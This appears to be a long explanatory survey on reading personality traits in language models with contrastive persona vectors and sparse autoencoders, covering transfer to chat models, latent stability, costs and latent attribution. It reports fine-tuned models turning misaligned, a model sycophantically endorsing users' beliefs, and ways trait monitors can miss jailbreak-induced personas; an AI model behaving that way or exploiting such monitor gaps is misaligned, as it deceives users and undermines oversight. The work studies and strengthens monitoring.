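A trait's direction can change without fine-tuning. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at ICML 2026, prompted a model to play different personas and rebuilt the trait vectors under each one. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended substantially on the persona, and the differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas. Steering effects and probe performance also differed more where the directions differed more.

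Researchers usually build trait vectors with the model in its default role as an assistant. Readings may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from that role, which is when monitoring matters most. For example, a persona vector for cruelty might work well while the model is polite but underestimate the cruelty of a character produced by a jailbreak.

The two studies measured different things, which may be why this result seems to conflict with the cosine of 0.97 for models trained to play a character. Sturgeon and colleagues studied truth, and they fitted their probes to plain statements with no instruction to play the character. The fine-tuned models may have represented those statements much as the original did because nothing in the text prompted them to play Darwin. Reconciling the results properly would require building directions for truth and for several traits in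 the same models, with and without a persona prompt.

Some directions seem to keep working when the context changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B or Qwen-3.5-122B would choose, and found a direction that tracked the model's preferences as they shifted across a range of prompts and situations. A good trait readout should track such shifts, which suggests testing each direction under several personas before relying on it.

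### Base-model dictionaries on fine-tuned models

Sparse autoencoders raise the same questions about direction and scale, but researchers have mostly tested how well a dictionary trained on a base model reconstructs the chat model's activations. The reconstructions are generally good.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting web text. With an SAE trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model, the loss rose by 0.863 on the base model and by 0.886 on the chat model, a difference of less than 3%. But the increase was already considerable on the base model, and a chat model should resemble its base most on web text.

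*Gemma Scope* (2024) tested SAEs on 1,024 conversations generated by the Gemma 2 9B chat model and also concluded that SAEs trained on the base model transfer to the chat model. It suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses existing features, and adds some new chat features that matter less for predicting the next token. If so, base-model SAEs would suit personas from the original training text, such as villains and satirists, better than habits the model first learned as an assistant.

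How well an SAE transfers from a base model to its fine-tuned version can depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. An SAE trained on the base version and one trained on the instruction-tuned version performed almost identically on the instruction-tuned model at five layers, but not at the deepest layer. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o reads the middle layer, where transfer is probably more reliable.

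#### A good average can hide a bad fit for one trait

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took SAEs trained on a Gemma base model and continued training a copy of each on a large collection of real chats. The original and chat-trained versions scored similarly on prediction loss, the usual measure. But the chat-trained version reconstructed the direction associated with refusing a request with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the original.

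Even at the best possible length, a reconstruction with a cosine of 0.86 to the refusal direction would miss 1 − 0.86² = 26% of that direction's squared length, compared with 4% for a cosine of 0.98. Chat training instills refusal, so it's unsurprising that a base dictionary represents it less well. A single trait contributes very little to the average error, so tracking a trait requires checking how much of that particular trait the dictionary reconstructs.

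#### A latent can fall silent because others rise

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a latent's strength stays comparable. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents, so whether one latent is active depends on the strength of all the others. The toy SAE described earlier keeps two. On a gushing reply about soup, the flattery latent scored 5 and the cooking latent 2, so a third latent, at 0.5, was set to zero.

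Suppose that fine-tuning changes only the third latent's score, from 0.5 to 2.5. The activation becomes

5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.8, 0, −0.6) = (5, 2, 2.5)

Its projection onto the cooking direction is still 2, but the SAE now keeps only the 5 and the 2.5, so the cooking latent's strength drops to zero. A monitor based on that latent would show cooking as gone, even though the model represents it exactly as before.

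TopK keeps only the 64 highest-scoring latents, so changes in other latents mainly affect those near the cutoff, and a strong persona latent is unlikely to be affected. A weak one that rises from zero is more suspect, because it may have entered the top 64 only when another latent's score fell. Researchers can rule this out by comparing the scores before TopK is applied.

### When a fixed dictionary is no longer enough

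A fixed dictionary suits brief, narrow fine-tuning like OpenAI's better than full post-training, but no study appears to have measured how much a model can be trained before the dictionary stops being reliable. The most direct warning sign is that the dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations on chats, or a direction known to matter, clearly worse than the old model's.

One remedy is to keep training the dictionary on chats, as in the refusal study. This improves the fit to the new model but does not directly show what changed. A crosscoder shows this by representing both models with a shared set of latents. In the standard design, it reads both models' activations for the same token, computes one strength *z* for each latent, and rebuilds the two activations with separate directions. Each latent contributes *z* × *d*(old) to the old model's reconstruction and *z* × *d*(new) to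 the new model's.

Comparing the two directions then shows whether the concept's representation has changed, which the crossed test checks for a single trait. If the directions have the same length and a cosine near 1, both models represent the concept in the same way. A low cosine means that the direction has turned. If the old model's direction has a length near zero, the concept may be new.

That last inference has often been wrong. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the standard crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a concept look new when both models have it, and often did so in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule, which limits the average number of active latents directly, gave more trustworthy results. The latents it found only in the chat model were causally effective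 and included ones for false information, personal questions and several different reasons to refuse.

Switching to a crosscoder makes it harder to keep tracking a trait that was measured with a fixed latent. A crosscoder gives each latent a single strength for both models, so it doesn't produce the before-and-after difference that OpenAI used to rank latents. Its latents and their labels are also new, and none of the latents is guaranteed to match the old one. A developer who needs a continuous record could keep tracking the familiar latents with the fixed dictionary and use the crosscoder to look for what that dictionary misses.

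### Retraining an SAE from another random start

Two SAEs trained on the same model, with the same text and settings, can learn different latents because training starts from random numbers. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often this happens by training 96 TopK SAEs on the activations at layer 7 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of which could be active at once. Each training run used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the random start differed.

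They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. If latent *i* reappeared in *Xᵢ* of the 95 other SAEs, its estimated reappearance rate is

*pᵢ* = *Xᵢ* / 95

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

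Unstable latents were active on fewer tokens than stable ones and tended to track the surface of the text. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often represented phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Removing unstable latents did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often.

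This is mildly encouraging for persona latents, which track broad themes and, in OpenAI's case, strongly affect behavior. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the study didn't look at personas. OpenAI's dictionary also uses TopK with 64 active latents, but it has 128 times as many latents in total, and a larger dictionary can divide the same concept in more ways.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%. The type of SAE mattered more. The older design, which penalizes the sum of the latents' strengths, had almost no unstable latents, but it accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE improved the reconstruction but made the latents less stable.

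Reappearance is also a check on labels. Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs trained on a random, untrained model can receive convincing automatic explanations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, some explanations again scored well, but the share of stable latents was much smaller. Reappearance is therefore better evidence than a plausible label that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

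#### Different latents in the same region

The directions of unstable latents lie in a region of activation space, called a subspace, that is much the same from one SAE to the next, so these latents are not just noise. The SAEs differ in how they divide up that subspace.

Suppose one SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second SAE has three that span the same space, with directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The highest cosine between the two sets is 2/3, so at a matching threshold of 0.7, no latent in the first SAE has a match in the second. The activation (3, 0, 0) has projections 3, 0 and 0 onto the first set and 2, −1 and 2 onto the second. The individual projections differ, but their squares sum to 9 for both sets, so both give the activation a length of 3 in this subspace.

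Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability with artificial activations made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every random start, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They say the result shows one way instability can arise, but doesn't prove that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

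A reading of the whole region would survive retraining better than a reading of one latent, but it would be vaguer. In GPT-2, the unstable latents' directions effectively used nearly three-quarters as many dimensions as the stable ones', so their region must contain many unrelated concepts. A small region that covered only sarcasm would be far more useful, but no one has yet tested whether such regions for individual traits reappear after retraining.

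### How much data a repeatable latent needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE can work well long before its latents stabilize. They trained several types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the SAEs came close to the reference both in reconstruction and in detecting a concept with a single latent chosen for the purpose.

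The latents themselves were much less alike. The researchers paired each latent with one in the reference SAE, first by its encoder row and then by its direction. They counted it as a strict match if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Same partner by both methods: BatchTopK | Strict match: BatchTopK | Strict match: older penalty design |
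|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Most latents thus had a recognizable partner well before they had a close one, and a recognizable partner can respond to different things. In one pair with moderate similarity, the small-data latent responded to words about medicine and cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and formatting. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparisons such as "more than".

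These shares are much lower than the 75% average for GPT-2, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Ghosh and colleagues required both the encoder rows and the directions to match, and allowed each reference latent only one match. Some latents might also fail to match even between two SAEs each trained on 500 million tokens. The rise from 2% to 29% is more reliable because it uses the same matching standard throughout.

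OpenAI trained its GPT-4o dictionary on 136 billion tokens, or about 65,000 per latent. The GPT-2 dictionaries had about 61,000 per latent, so by this crude measure, too little data is unlikely to be the main threat to latent #10. It is a greater risk for researchers who train their own dictionaries on a small budget and judge them by reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever a claim rests on individual latents.

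### A trait tracked by one latent

As long as OpenAI keeps the same dictionary, training another from a different random start can't affect latent #10's readings. Steering results for that latent's direction also remain valid, even if no other dictionary contains it. Instability between dictionaries matters when someone replaces the dictionary or claims that a latent is a natural unit of the model's character rather than the product of one convenient way to divide it.

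A single retraining can provide a good deal of information about a latent. In the GPT-2 study, 10% of latents were unstable, and each of these had at most a 5% chance of reappearing in a given SAE. Since 75% of all latents reappear on average, the chance that a randomly chosen latent is unstable, given that it reappeared once, is at most

0.10 × 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 0.7%

This figure may not hold for larger models or for persona latents, but the reasoning still applies. If latent #10 had a close match in a second dictionary for GPT-4o, it would be much harder to dismiss as an accident of the first. Vetter and colleagues found a similar latent in Gemma 3 27B, but this is weaker evidence of the same kind because it comes from a different model and they matched it by meaning.

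Latents that match across two dictionaries aren't necessarily interchangeable. A cosine of 0.7 means the directions are about 45 degrees apart, so the readings could jump when a developer switches from one to the other, even if the model hasn't changed. A prudent developer would run both dictionaries on the same answers for a while, confirm that the new latent responds to the same texts, and set a new threshold.

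Readouts of traits that several latents share are more vulnerable to retraining the dictionary. Four of OpenAI's ten persona latents represent kinds of sarcasm, and a retrained dictionary might divide sarcasm differently, with one latent for insults and another for parody. The "sarcasm in fiction" latent would then have no counterpart, although the model would be as sarcastic as before. Tracking the whole group reduces this risk if someone finds the corresponding group in the new dictionary.

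Contrastive directions are computed without random initialization, so rebuilding one with the same prompts on the same model gives nearly the same result, even with a different judge model. However, changing the elicitation format can rotate the direction considerably. Developers who want to compare readings over several years should save the prompts, the filtered answers and a fixed set of reference texts along with the direction.

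## What each readout costs in labels, computation and human time

Each readout takes some setup before it can measure any trait, more work for each trait, and a little more for each reading. A contrastive direction needs almost no setup, but every trait needs its own set of judged answers. A sparse autoencoder needs a lot of setup. Training it requires no labels, but people and language models then have to work out what the latents mean. If someone else has already trained an autoencoder and labeled its latents, most of the setup is done.

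### Answers and judge scores for one trait

To build a contrastive direction, a person writes the trait's name and a short description, and a language model expands them into instructions, questions and a rubric. That takes only a few calls. Most of the computation goes into writing and scoring the answers. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), the researchers combined 8 instructions with 15 questions for each side of a trait, which makes 2 × 8 × 15 = 240 answers. GPT-4o scored each answer twice, once for the trait and once for coherence. Other studies used similar numbers:

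| Study | Instructions × questions per side | Answers per trait | Judge scores per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 5 × 20 | 200 | 400 |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | 8 × 15 | 240 | 480 |
| *Neural Transparency* | 5 × 40 | 400 | 400 |

The 200 answers for a trait require little computation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues limited each answer to 64 tokens, so the full set contains at most 12,800 tokens, and they ran all their experiments on a single A100 graphics processor.

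A researcher has to generate more pairs if the filter is strict or the prompt format is awkward. At the pass rates in the comparison of formats, getting 100 usable pairs would mean generating about 140 with descriptions, 360 with stories or 710 with dialogue.

The total number of answers grows in proportion to the number of traits. Lu and colleagues' 4,800 answers for each of 240 traits come to about 1.15 million. The number of tests grows faster when traits are combined. The 53 traits in Zeng and colleagues' audit form 1,378 pairs, and they tested only the 171 pairs of general traits.

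Checking a direction can take more answers than building it. To test each one, Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated 200 continuations with steering and another 200 without. They also steered with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels, using three versions of each. If each version needed 200 continuations, these controls took 1,200, six times as many as steering with the real direction. The controls were worth running because they showed that the real directions changed the trait score 3 to 10 times as much as the random and shuffled ones. Researchers can reduce the work elsewhere by not searching for the best layer. *Persona Matters*, for example, uses the layer halfway through each model for every trait.

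The method also requires manual work. For the dialogue format, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft examples and then edited them by hand. For the stories, they used a Llama model with its refusals removed, because leading models routinely refused to write malicious characters. They then filtered and rewrote the results. They compared the formats only for the trait evil because preparing the prompts took so much human effort.

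### How well the judge replaces people

A judge model saves people from labeling hundreds of answers per trait, but any mistakes it makes affect the direction computed from its labels. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against two people. Each person compared pairs of answers, one scored below 20 for a trait by the judge and the other above 70.

| Trait | First person agreed with the judge | Second person agreed with the judge |
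|---|---|---|
| Evil | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Sycophantic | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Impolite | 28 of 30 | 37 of 38 |
| Humorous | 26 of 30 | 79 of 92 |
| All | 109 of 120 (91%) | 173 of 190 (91%) |

Guessing would give 50%, so the judge did well, though less so on humor. But these were easy comparisons, with at least 50 points between the two scores. The filter splits answers at a score of 50, and this check provides no evidence about how accurately the judge scores answers near that cutoff.

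Random mistakes do little damage. Suppose that 9% of the answers in each group really belong in the other, and that they are typical of the group they belong in. If *p* is the true average for answers with the trait and *q* the true average for those without it, the computed difference is

(0.91*p* + 0.09*q*) − (0.91*q* + 0.09*p*) = 0.82(*p* − *q*)

The direction is 18% shorter but points the same way, so scaling it to length 1 removes the error. A consistent bias in the judge is more serious, and a larger sample doesn't correct it. If the judge gives sarcastic answers higher scores for evil, more of them will pass the filter and the direction will tilt toward sarcasm. The same judge may then score the steering results with the same bias. In the OLMo-3 study, switching to a second judge barely changed the directions. This makes a bias specific to one judge less likely, but both judges could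 share a bias.

Judges also have more trouble with finer distinctions. When GPT-4.1 classified evil answers, it found all six that humans had labelled as cruelty for pleasure but missed three of the seven they had labelled as harm in the name of an ideal. So few examples give only a rough estimate of its accuracy, but the misses are a reason for caution about the differences the researchers reported between kinds of evil.

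OpenAI's procedure also relies on a judge. For every model they called misaligned, Wang and colleagues read a sample of the high-scoring answers and confirmed that most were misaligned. This guards against false alarms, but it can't reveal misaligned answers that the judge scored low.

### Training a dictionary

Training a sparse autoencoder needs no judge, only text and computing power. The budgets vary enormously. An open dictionary for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B provides a useful comparison with OpenAI's:

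| | GPT-4o dictionary | Open Llama 3.1 8B dictionary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 2.1 million | 131,072 | 16 |
| Training tokens | 136 billion | 500 million | 272 |
| Tokens per latent | 65,000 | 3,800 | 17 |

The computation needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens. By that measure, OpenAI's dictionary took about 16 × 272 ≈ 4,400 times as much as the Llama dictionary, and more if GPT-4o's activation vectors are longer than Llama's. Because the Llama dictionary had so few tokens per latent, there is more reason to check that its latents reappear after retraining.

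Training a full set of SAEs takes much more computation than training one. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 Nvidia H20 processors to train SAEs for three Qwen3 chat models. For the two smaller models, they trained SAEs at every layer on the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. Someone who wants to read a few traits needs only one SAE, usually at a middle layer.

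### The cost returns in interpretation

Reading OpenAI's 2.1 million latents at one minute each would take a person 35,000 hours, or more than 17 years of full-time work. Language models can write the labels instead, but many of those labels are poor. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens for Qwen3-8B. They had one language model describe a sample of 1,000 latents and another test whether each description predicted when the latent was active. Only about 20% passed, so a researcher would have to generate about five descriptions for each usable label.

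Better training doesn't necessarily reduce this effort. Naihin and Stambler also tried an encoder that depends mainly on an activation's direction and much less on its length. With this encoder, the best single latent classified text correctly 81% of the time on average, up from 67%, but the share of latents that passed the description test stayed at about 20%.

Wang and colleagues avoided labeling the whole dictionary by testing latents first and interpreting only the ten that mattered most. They steered with 1,000 latents at one strength, then with 40 of them at 15 strengths:

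1,000 + 40 × 15 = 1,600 settings

With one answer to each of the 44 prompts, this comes to

1,600 × 44 = 70,400 judged answers

The true number of answers is probably higher, because the researchers replaced incoherent ones. They also subtracted the final ten latents from the misaligned models. Trying each latent at 15 strengths on all nine models would require 10 × 15 × 9 × 44 = 59,400 answers.

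The search used 70,400 answers to find ten persona latents. At 400 answers per trait, that would be enough for 176 persona vectors, so the search is an inefficient way to get readouts for traits that somebody could have named. Its advantage is that no one had to name the traits first. With a better initial ranking, the search could steer with only 100 candidates, which would cut the first round from 44,000 answers to 4,400.

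### Dictionaries that are already public

*Gemma Scope* notes that the high cost of training a comprehensive set of SAEs limits research outside industry. Google DeepMind released its set so that others would not have to train their own, and several groups have since released sets too. Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a recent one in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It has two versions of the SAE for every layer of seven models, 544 in all.

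| Collection | Models covered |
|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and some layers of 27B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B |

The website Neuronpedia lets people look up latents from *Gemma Scope* and other dictionaries, including the one for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and a similar one for Qwen2.5 7B. For these models, a researcher can start with a dictionary, and often with labels, using almost no computation or human time.

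The available dictionaries may still not suit the purpose. Most of those in *Gemma Scope* and *Qwen-Scope* were trained on base models. Of Qwen-Scope's seven models, only Qwen3.5 27B is a chat version, so anyone reading the character of the other six models' chat versions has to check that the dictionary transfers. He et al. trained their dictionaries on chat models and said in June 2026 that they would release the weights in the coming months. Their dictionaries for Qwen3 8B cover only the first nine of 36 layers, stopping well before the middle layers where researchers usually look for personas.

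Users also have to prepare activations in the way each dictionary requires. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the two Gemma collections and Llama Scope leave out start- and end-of-text tokens, while Qwen-Scope leaves out activations with unusually large norms but doesn't specify the exact cutoff. A user who prepares activations incorrectly could mistake an artifact for a change in the model.

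None of these collections covers ChatGPT or Claude. Outsiders also can't build contrastive directions for closed models, because they can't record the models' activations.

### One reading

Once a readout exists, using it takes very little computation. If a model's activation for each token has 4,096 numbers, projecting it onto a contrastive direction takes 4,096 multiplications. A judge model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion multiplications for each token it reads, roughly two million times as many. This saving applies when the model is already running. Scoring old transcripts requires running them through the model again.

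Reading one latent can take more computation than a projection, depending on the sparsity rule. TopK keeps only the highest-scoring latents, so the SAE has to score every latent to read one. For 131,072 latents, that takes 131,072 × 4,096 ≈ 540 million multiplications per token, or about 7% of the computation needed to run an 8-billion-weight model. *Gemma Scope* and He and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. A monitor can then score one latent and compare it with its threshold without scoring the rest, so a reading takes about as much computation as a projection.

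### When a dictionary pays for itself

Let *F* be the fixed cost of a dictionary, *c* the cost of building one contrastive direction, and *d* the cost of finding one suitable latent. The dictionary becomes cheaper once the number of traits exceeds

*n* = *F* / (*c* − *d*)

For a rough estimate, take the open Llama dictionary and measure every cost in tokens processed by an 8-billion-weight model. Assume that:

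- an answer has 200 tokens, which the model processes once to write the answer and once more to record its activations
- the judge reads 500 tokens for each of two scores, at the same cost per token
- training the dictionary adds 40% to the cost of running the model on 500 million tokens, since the SAE has about 1.1 billion weights and training takes about three multiplications per weight
- a language model reads 2,000 tokens to label each latent
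- the labels are good enough to find the right latent at no further cost, so *d* = 0

Each judged answer then uses 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 tokens. The dictionary takes 700 million tokens to train and 262 million to label, equal to 687,000 judged answers. At 400 answers per trait, the dictionary starts to save tokens after about 1,700 traits. That threshold rises to about 3,400 traits at the 200 answers per trait that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used, and falls to about 140 at the 4,800 that Lu and colleagues used.

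These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and they leave out the work of checking each readout. The last assumption also favors the dictionary. If finding a latent takes half as much work as building a direction, the number of traits needed doubles. If it takes the same labeled examples, *d* is at least as large as *c*, and the dictionary never saves anything, even if obtaining it took no work. *Qwen-Scope* describes choosing latents this way, by comparing positive and negative examples, as one of the two main approaches.

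Sometimes a much smaller search is enough. He et al. looked for refusal latents using a single example, a request for help with hacking and the reply that declined it. They then steered models toward refusal with selected latents, and measured success by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which needs no judge. With a public dictionary, that kind of search takes fewer resources than a persona vector, even for the first trait. But few traits are so easy to recognize. Flattery and cruelty have no stock phrases, so someone would still need varied examples and a judge to check that the latent was the right one.

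## Using dictionary latents and contrastive directions together

A latent's direction and a contrastive direction are vectors in the same activation space, so researchers can use one to interpret, choose or build the other. They can interpret a difference between two average activations by finding the latents closest to it. They can choose latents from a dictionary using the same kind of labeled examples that are used to compute a contrastive direction. They can also describe in words a latent that a search has flagged, then build a contrastive direction from the description.

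### Reading a mean difference through a dictionary

A dictionary can supply labels for the difference between two average activations, which is otherwise a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers. In May 2025, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried this on the open chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar work on GPT-4o, and released what they had as a partial replication.

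They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of each model. About 70% of the text was typical pretraining text, about 30% was chat, and 0.5% came from datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, which also misaligned its answers to questions outside medicine. To find out what had changed at a given layer, they took four steps:

1. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same medical questions and recorded each model's activation at the last token before its reply.
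2. They averaged the activations for each model and subtracted the original's average from the fine-tuned model's, which gave a difference *δ*.
3. They computed the cosine similarity between *δ* and the direction of each of the SAE's 131,072 latents.
4. They kept the 200 latents with the highest similarity.

Suppose two toy models differ by *δ* = (2, 1, 2), and their dictionary has the four latents from the soup example. The cosine similarities between *δ* and the latents are 0.93 for flattery, 0.33 for cooking, 0.13 for latent 3 and −0.33 for latent 4, so the main change is toward flattery. Comparing a persona vector with the latents in the same way can show that a direction for one trait partly points toward another, as in the blend of cruelty and sarcasm.

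Ranking latents by their cosine similarity to *δ* will produce a top 200 whatever the fine-tuning did. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the similarities between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Even if *δ* were unrelated to every latent, about 200 of the 131,072 would have a similarity above 0.046 by chance.

To sort the list, the researchers found the texts on which each latent was most active, and had Claude Sonnet 4 describe the latent and rate its relevance to misalignment. They also steered with each latent while the model answered 32 multiple-choice questions, and measured how much this changed the probability of the misaligned option. This test takes little compute, but it is crude, because a latent that just made the model prefer answer "A" would also score well. The most effective latents were in layers 7 to 11 of Llama and layers 11 to 15 of Qwen.

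They picked ten latents from layer 11 of Llama and ten from layer 15 of Qwen. One Llama latent was most active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and when steered with it, the model wrote as if eager to cause chaos. Other Llama latents concerned psychological manipulation, doing the opposite of what is expected, and nonsense. Qwen's included sadism, fictional villains and sarcasm. These latents resemble the toxic and sarcastic personas in GPT-4o, although the models, dictionaries and ranking method differed.

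The researchers removed all ten of these latents at once from a single layer to test whether the fine-tuned models depended on them. GPT-4o-mini then graded 512 answers, 64 for each of eight standard questions. Misalignment fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained, so the ten latents can't be the whole cause.

Vetter and colleagues later searched the same two models with the same dictionaries, but ranked latents by how much their strength over all tokens rose compared with a model trained on good advice. Despite the different ranking method, the replication had already turned up three of the four Llama latents that they found could cause misalignment, and one of the five Qwen latents.

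#### Two warnings from the replication

Activations of the ten latents also rose in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though by less than after bad advice. A monitor that treated every rise as a sign of misalignment would therefore flag harmless training. One guess is that chat training strongly suppresses these latents and any further fine-tuning weakens that suppression. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds per model, and the sets of latents looked fairly stable across seeds.

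The second warning is that the text used to train a dictionary can affect which latents the search finds. The researchers trained three more SAEs for Llama's layer 11 on different mixtures and repeated the search. They found substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment when training on pretraining text alone than when training on chat data. This result is preliminary and covers one layer of one model. OpenAI found its toxic-persona latent with a dictionary trained only on text like GPT-4o's pretraining data, but that dictionary was much larger and trained on far more text, so chat data may matter most when the dictionary is small.

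Where researchers record activations also affects which latents they find. One of Llama's ten latents was most active on the opening quotation mark of a discriminatory remark. The researchers think they found it because they recorded activations just before the model began to reply, when it was preparing what to write.

#### Why the encoder gives a different answer

Feeding the mean difference into the SAE to see which latents become active can give misleading results, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They built a contrastive direction for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B, and ran both it and a vector of zeros through a published SAE. Four of the five most active latents were the same, and the strongest had an activation of 95 for corrigibility and 89 for zeros, so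 the list reflected the encoder more than the direction.

The cause is the encoder's fixed offset. Ordinary activations share a large component that is there whatever the text, and the encoder learns an offset that cancels it. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component:

(*x*₁ − *b*) − (*x*₂ − *b*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂

The encoder's offset corrects for a component that the difference vector no longer contains, and making the vector longer doesn't restore that component. Comparing *δ* with the latents' directions, as the replication did, avoids this problem because it doesn't use the encoder.

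Another problem is that an SAE can't assign a latent a negative strength, whereas a contrastive direction can point away from a latent that is more active in the negative answers. Of the latents active in either the positive or negative corrigibility answers, 51.2% were more active in the negative ones.

The toy dictionary shows how this can mislead. The flattery latent, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and latent 4, (0, 0.6, −0.8), have a cosine similarity of −0.64. Suppose two sets of answers differ only in that the first has one unit less of latent 4. The difference is (0, −0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with flattery, although neither set is more flattering. Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of latents with a similarity of −0.82. Cosine similarity has this weakness too, but it also gives −1 for latent 4. Anyone who reads both ends of the ranking would see what had changed, but a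 list of only the 200 highest values would leave it out.

They suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the negative set's latent strengths from the positive set's. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative, but each comparison includes the errors of two reconstructions. They didn't test the idea, but later work on personality uses versions of it to choose latents.

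### Choosing latents with labeled pairs

Researchers who have examples with and without a trait can search a dictionary for latents that distinguish the two sets. The simplest method compares how active each latent is on each set. OpenAI's latent attribution also takes into account how much each latent contributed to the answers.

#### Deriving latent attribution

Attribution estimates how much the loss *L* on a bad answer would rise if researchers reset the activation's projection onto a latent's direction to its average value. If *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the reset changes the activation *a* at one token of the prompt to

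*a*′ = *a* − ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)*d*

where *ā* is the average activation over many prompts. For a small change, the gradient *g* of the loss predicts the effect:

*L*(*a*′) − *L*(*a*) ≈ *g* · (*a*′ − *a*) = −(*g* · *d*)((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

The right-hand side is the attribution.

If the projection is 3 at some token and 1 on average, and *g* · *d* is −0.2 for a bad answer, the attribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so resetting the projection to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4. If *L* is the total loss on the answer, the bad answer would become about two-thirds as likely, since *e*^−0.4 ≈ 0.67. For a good answer to the same prompt, *g* · *d* might be 0.1, which gives an attribution of −0.2. The two attributions differ by 0.6, so the latent increases the bad answer's probability relative to the good one's by a factor of about 1.8.

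The projection is 3 in both calculations because both answers follow the same prompt. A contrastive direction computed from the prompt's tokens would be zero here, so researchers would have to compute it from the answers. Attribution can use the prompt because the gradient depends on which answer follows.

A latent has zero attribution when its projection equals its average, even if the gradient is steep. Steering with it might greatly change the model's behavior, but it didn't cause this answer. For the same reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers that the model wrote itself. They also warn that the approximation is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the actual and average projections.

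The formula uses only the latent's direction, so a persona vector could replace *d*. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also combines attribution with mean differences, but it tries to explain the direction itself. It prefers mean differences to trained classifiers for this purpose because it regards mean differences as more involved in causing the model's output.

#### Two case studies and one latent

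The first case study compares two ways of ranking latents, using 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on wrong health information. Ranking by attribution yielded more latents that could steer the model than ranking by increase in activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report that the top 100 latents by attribution also had a larger average effect on misalignment. Many of these latents' directions favored words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

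The second study concerned a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. It used 148 pairs of replies, each with one undesirable endorsement and one appropriate reply to the same prompt. Again, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could increase or reduce the behavior, and their average effect was larger.

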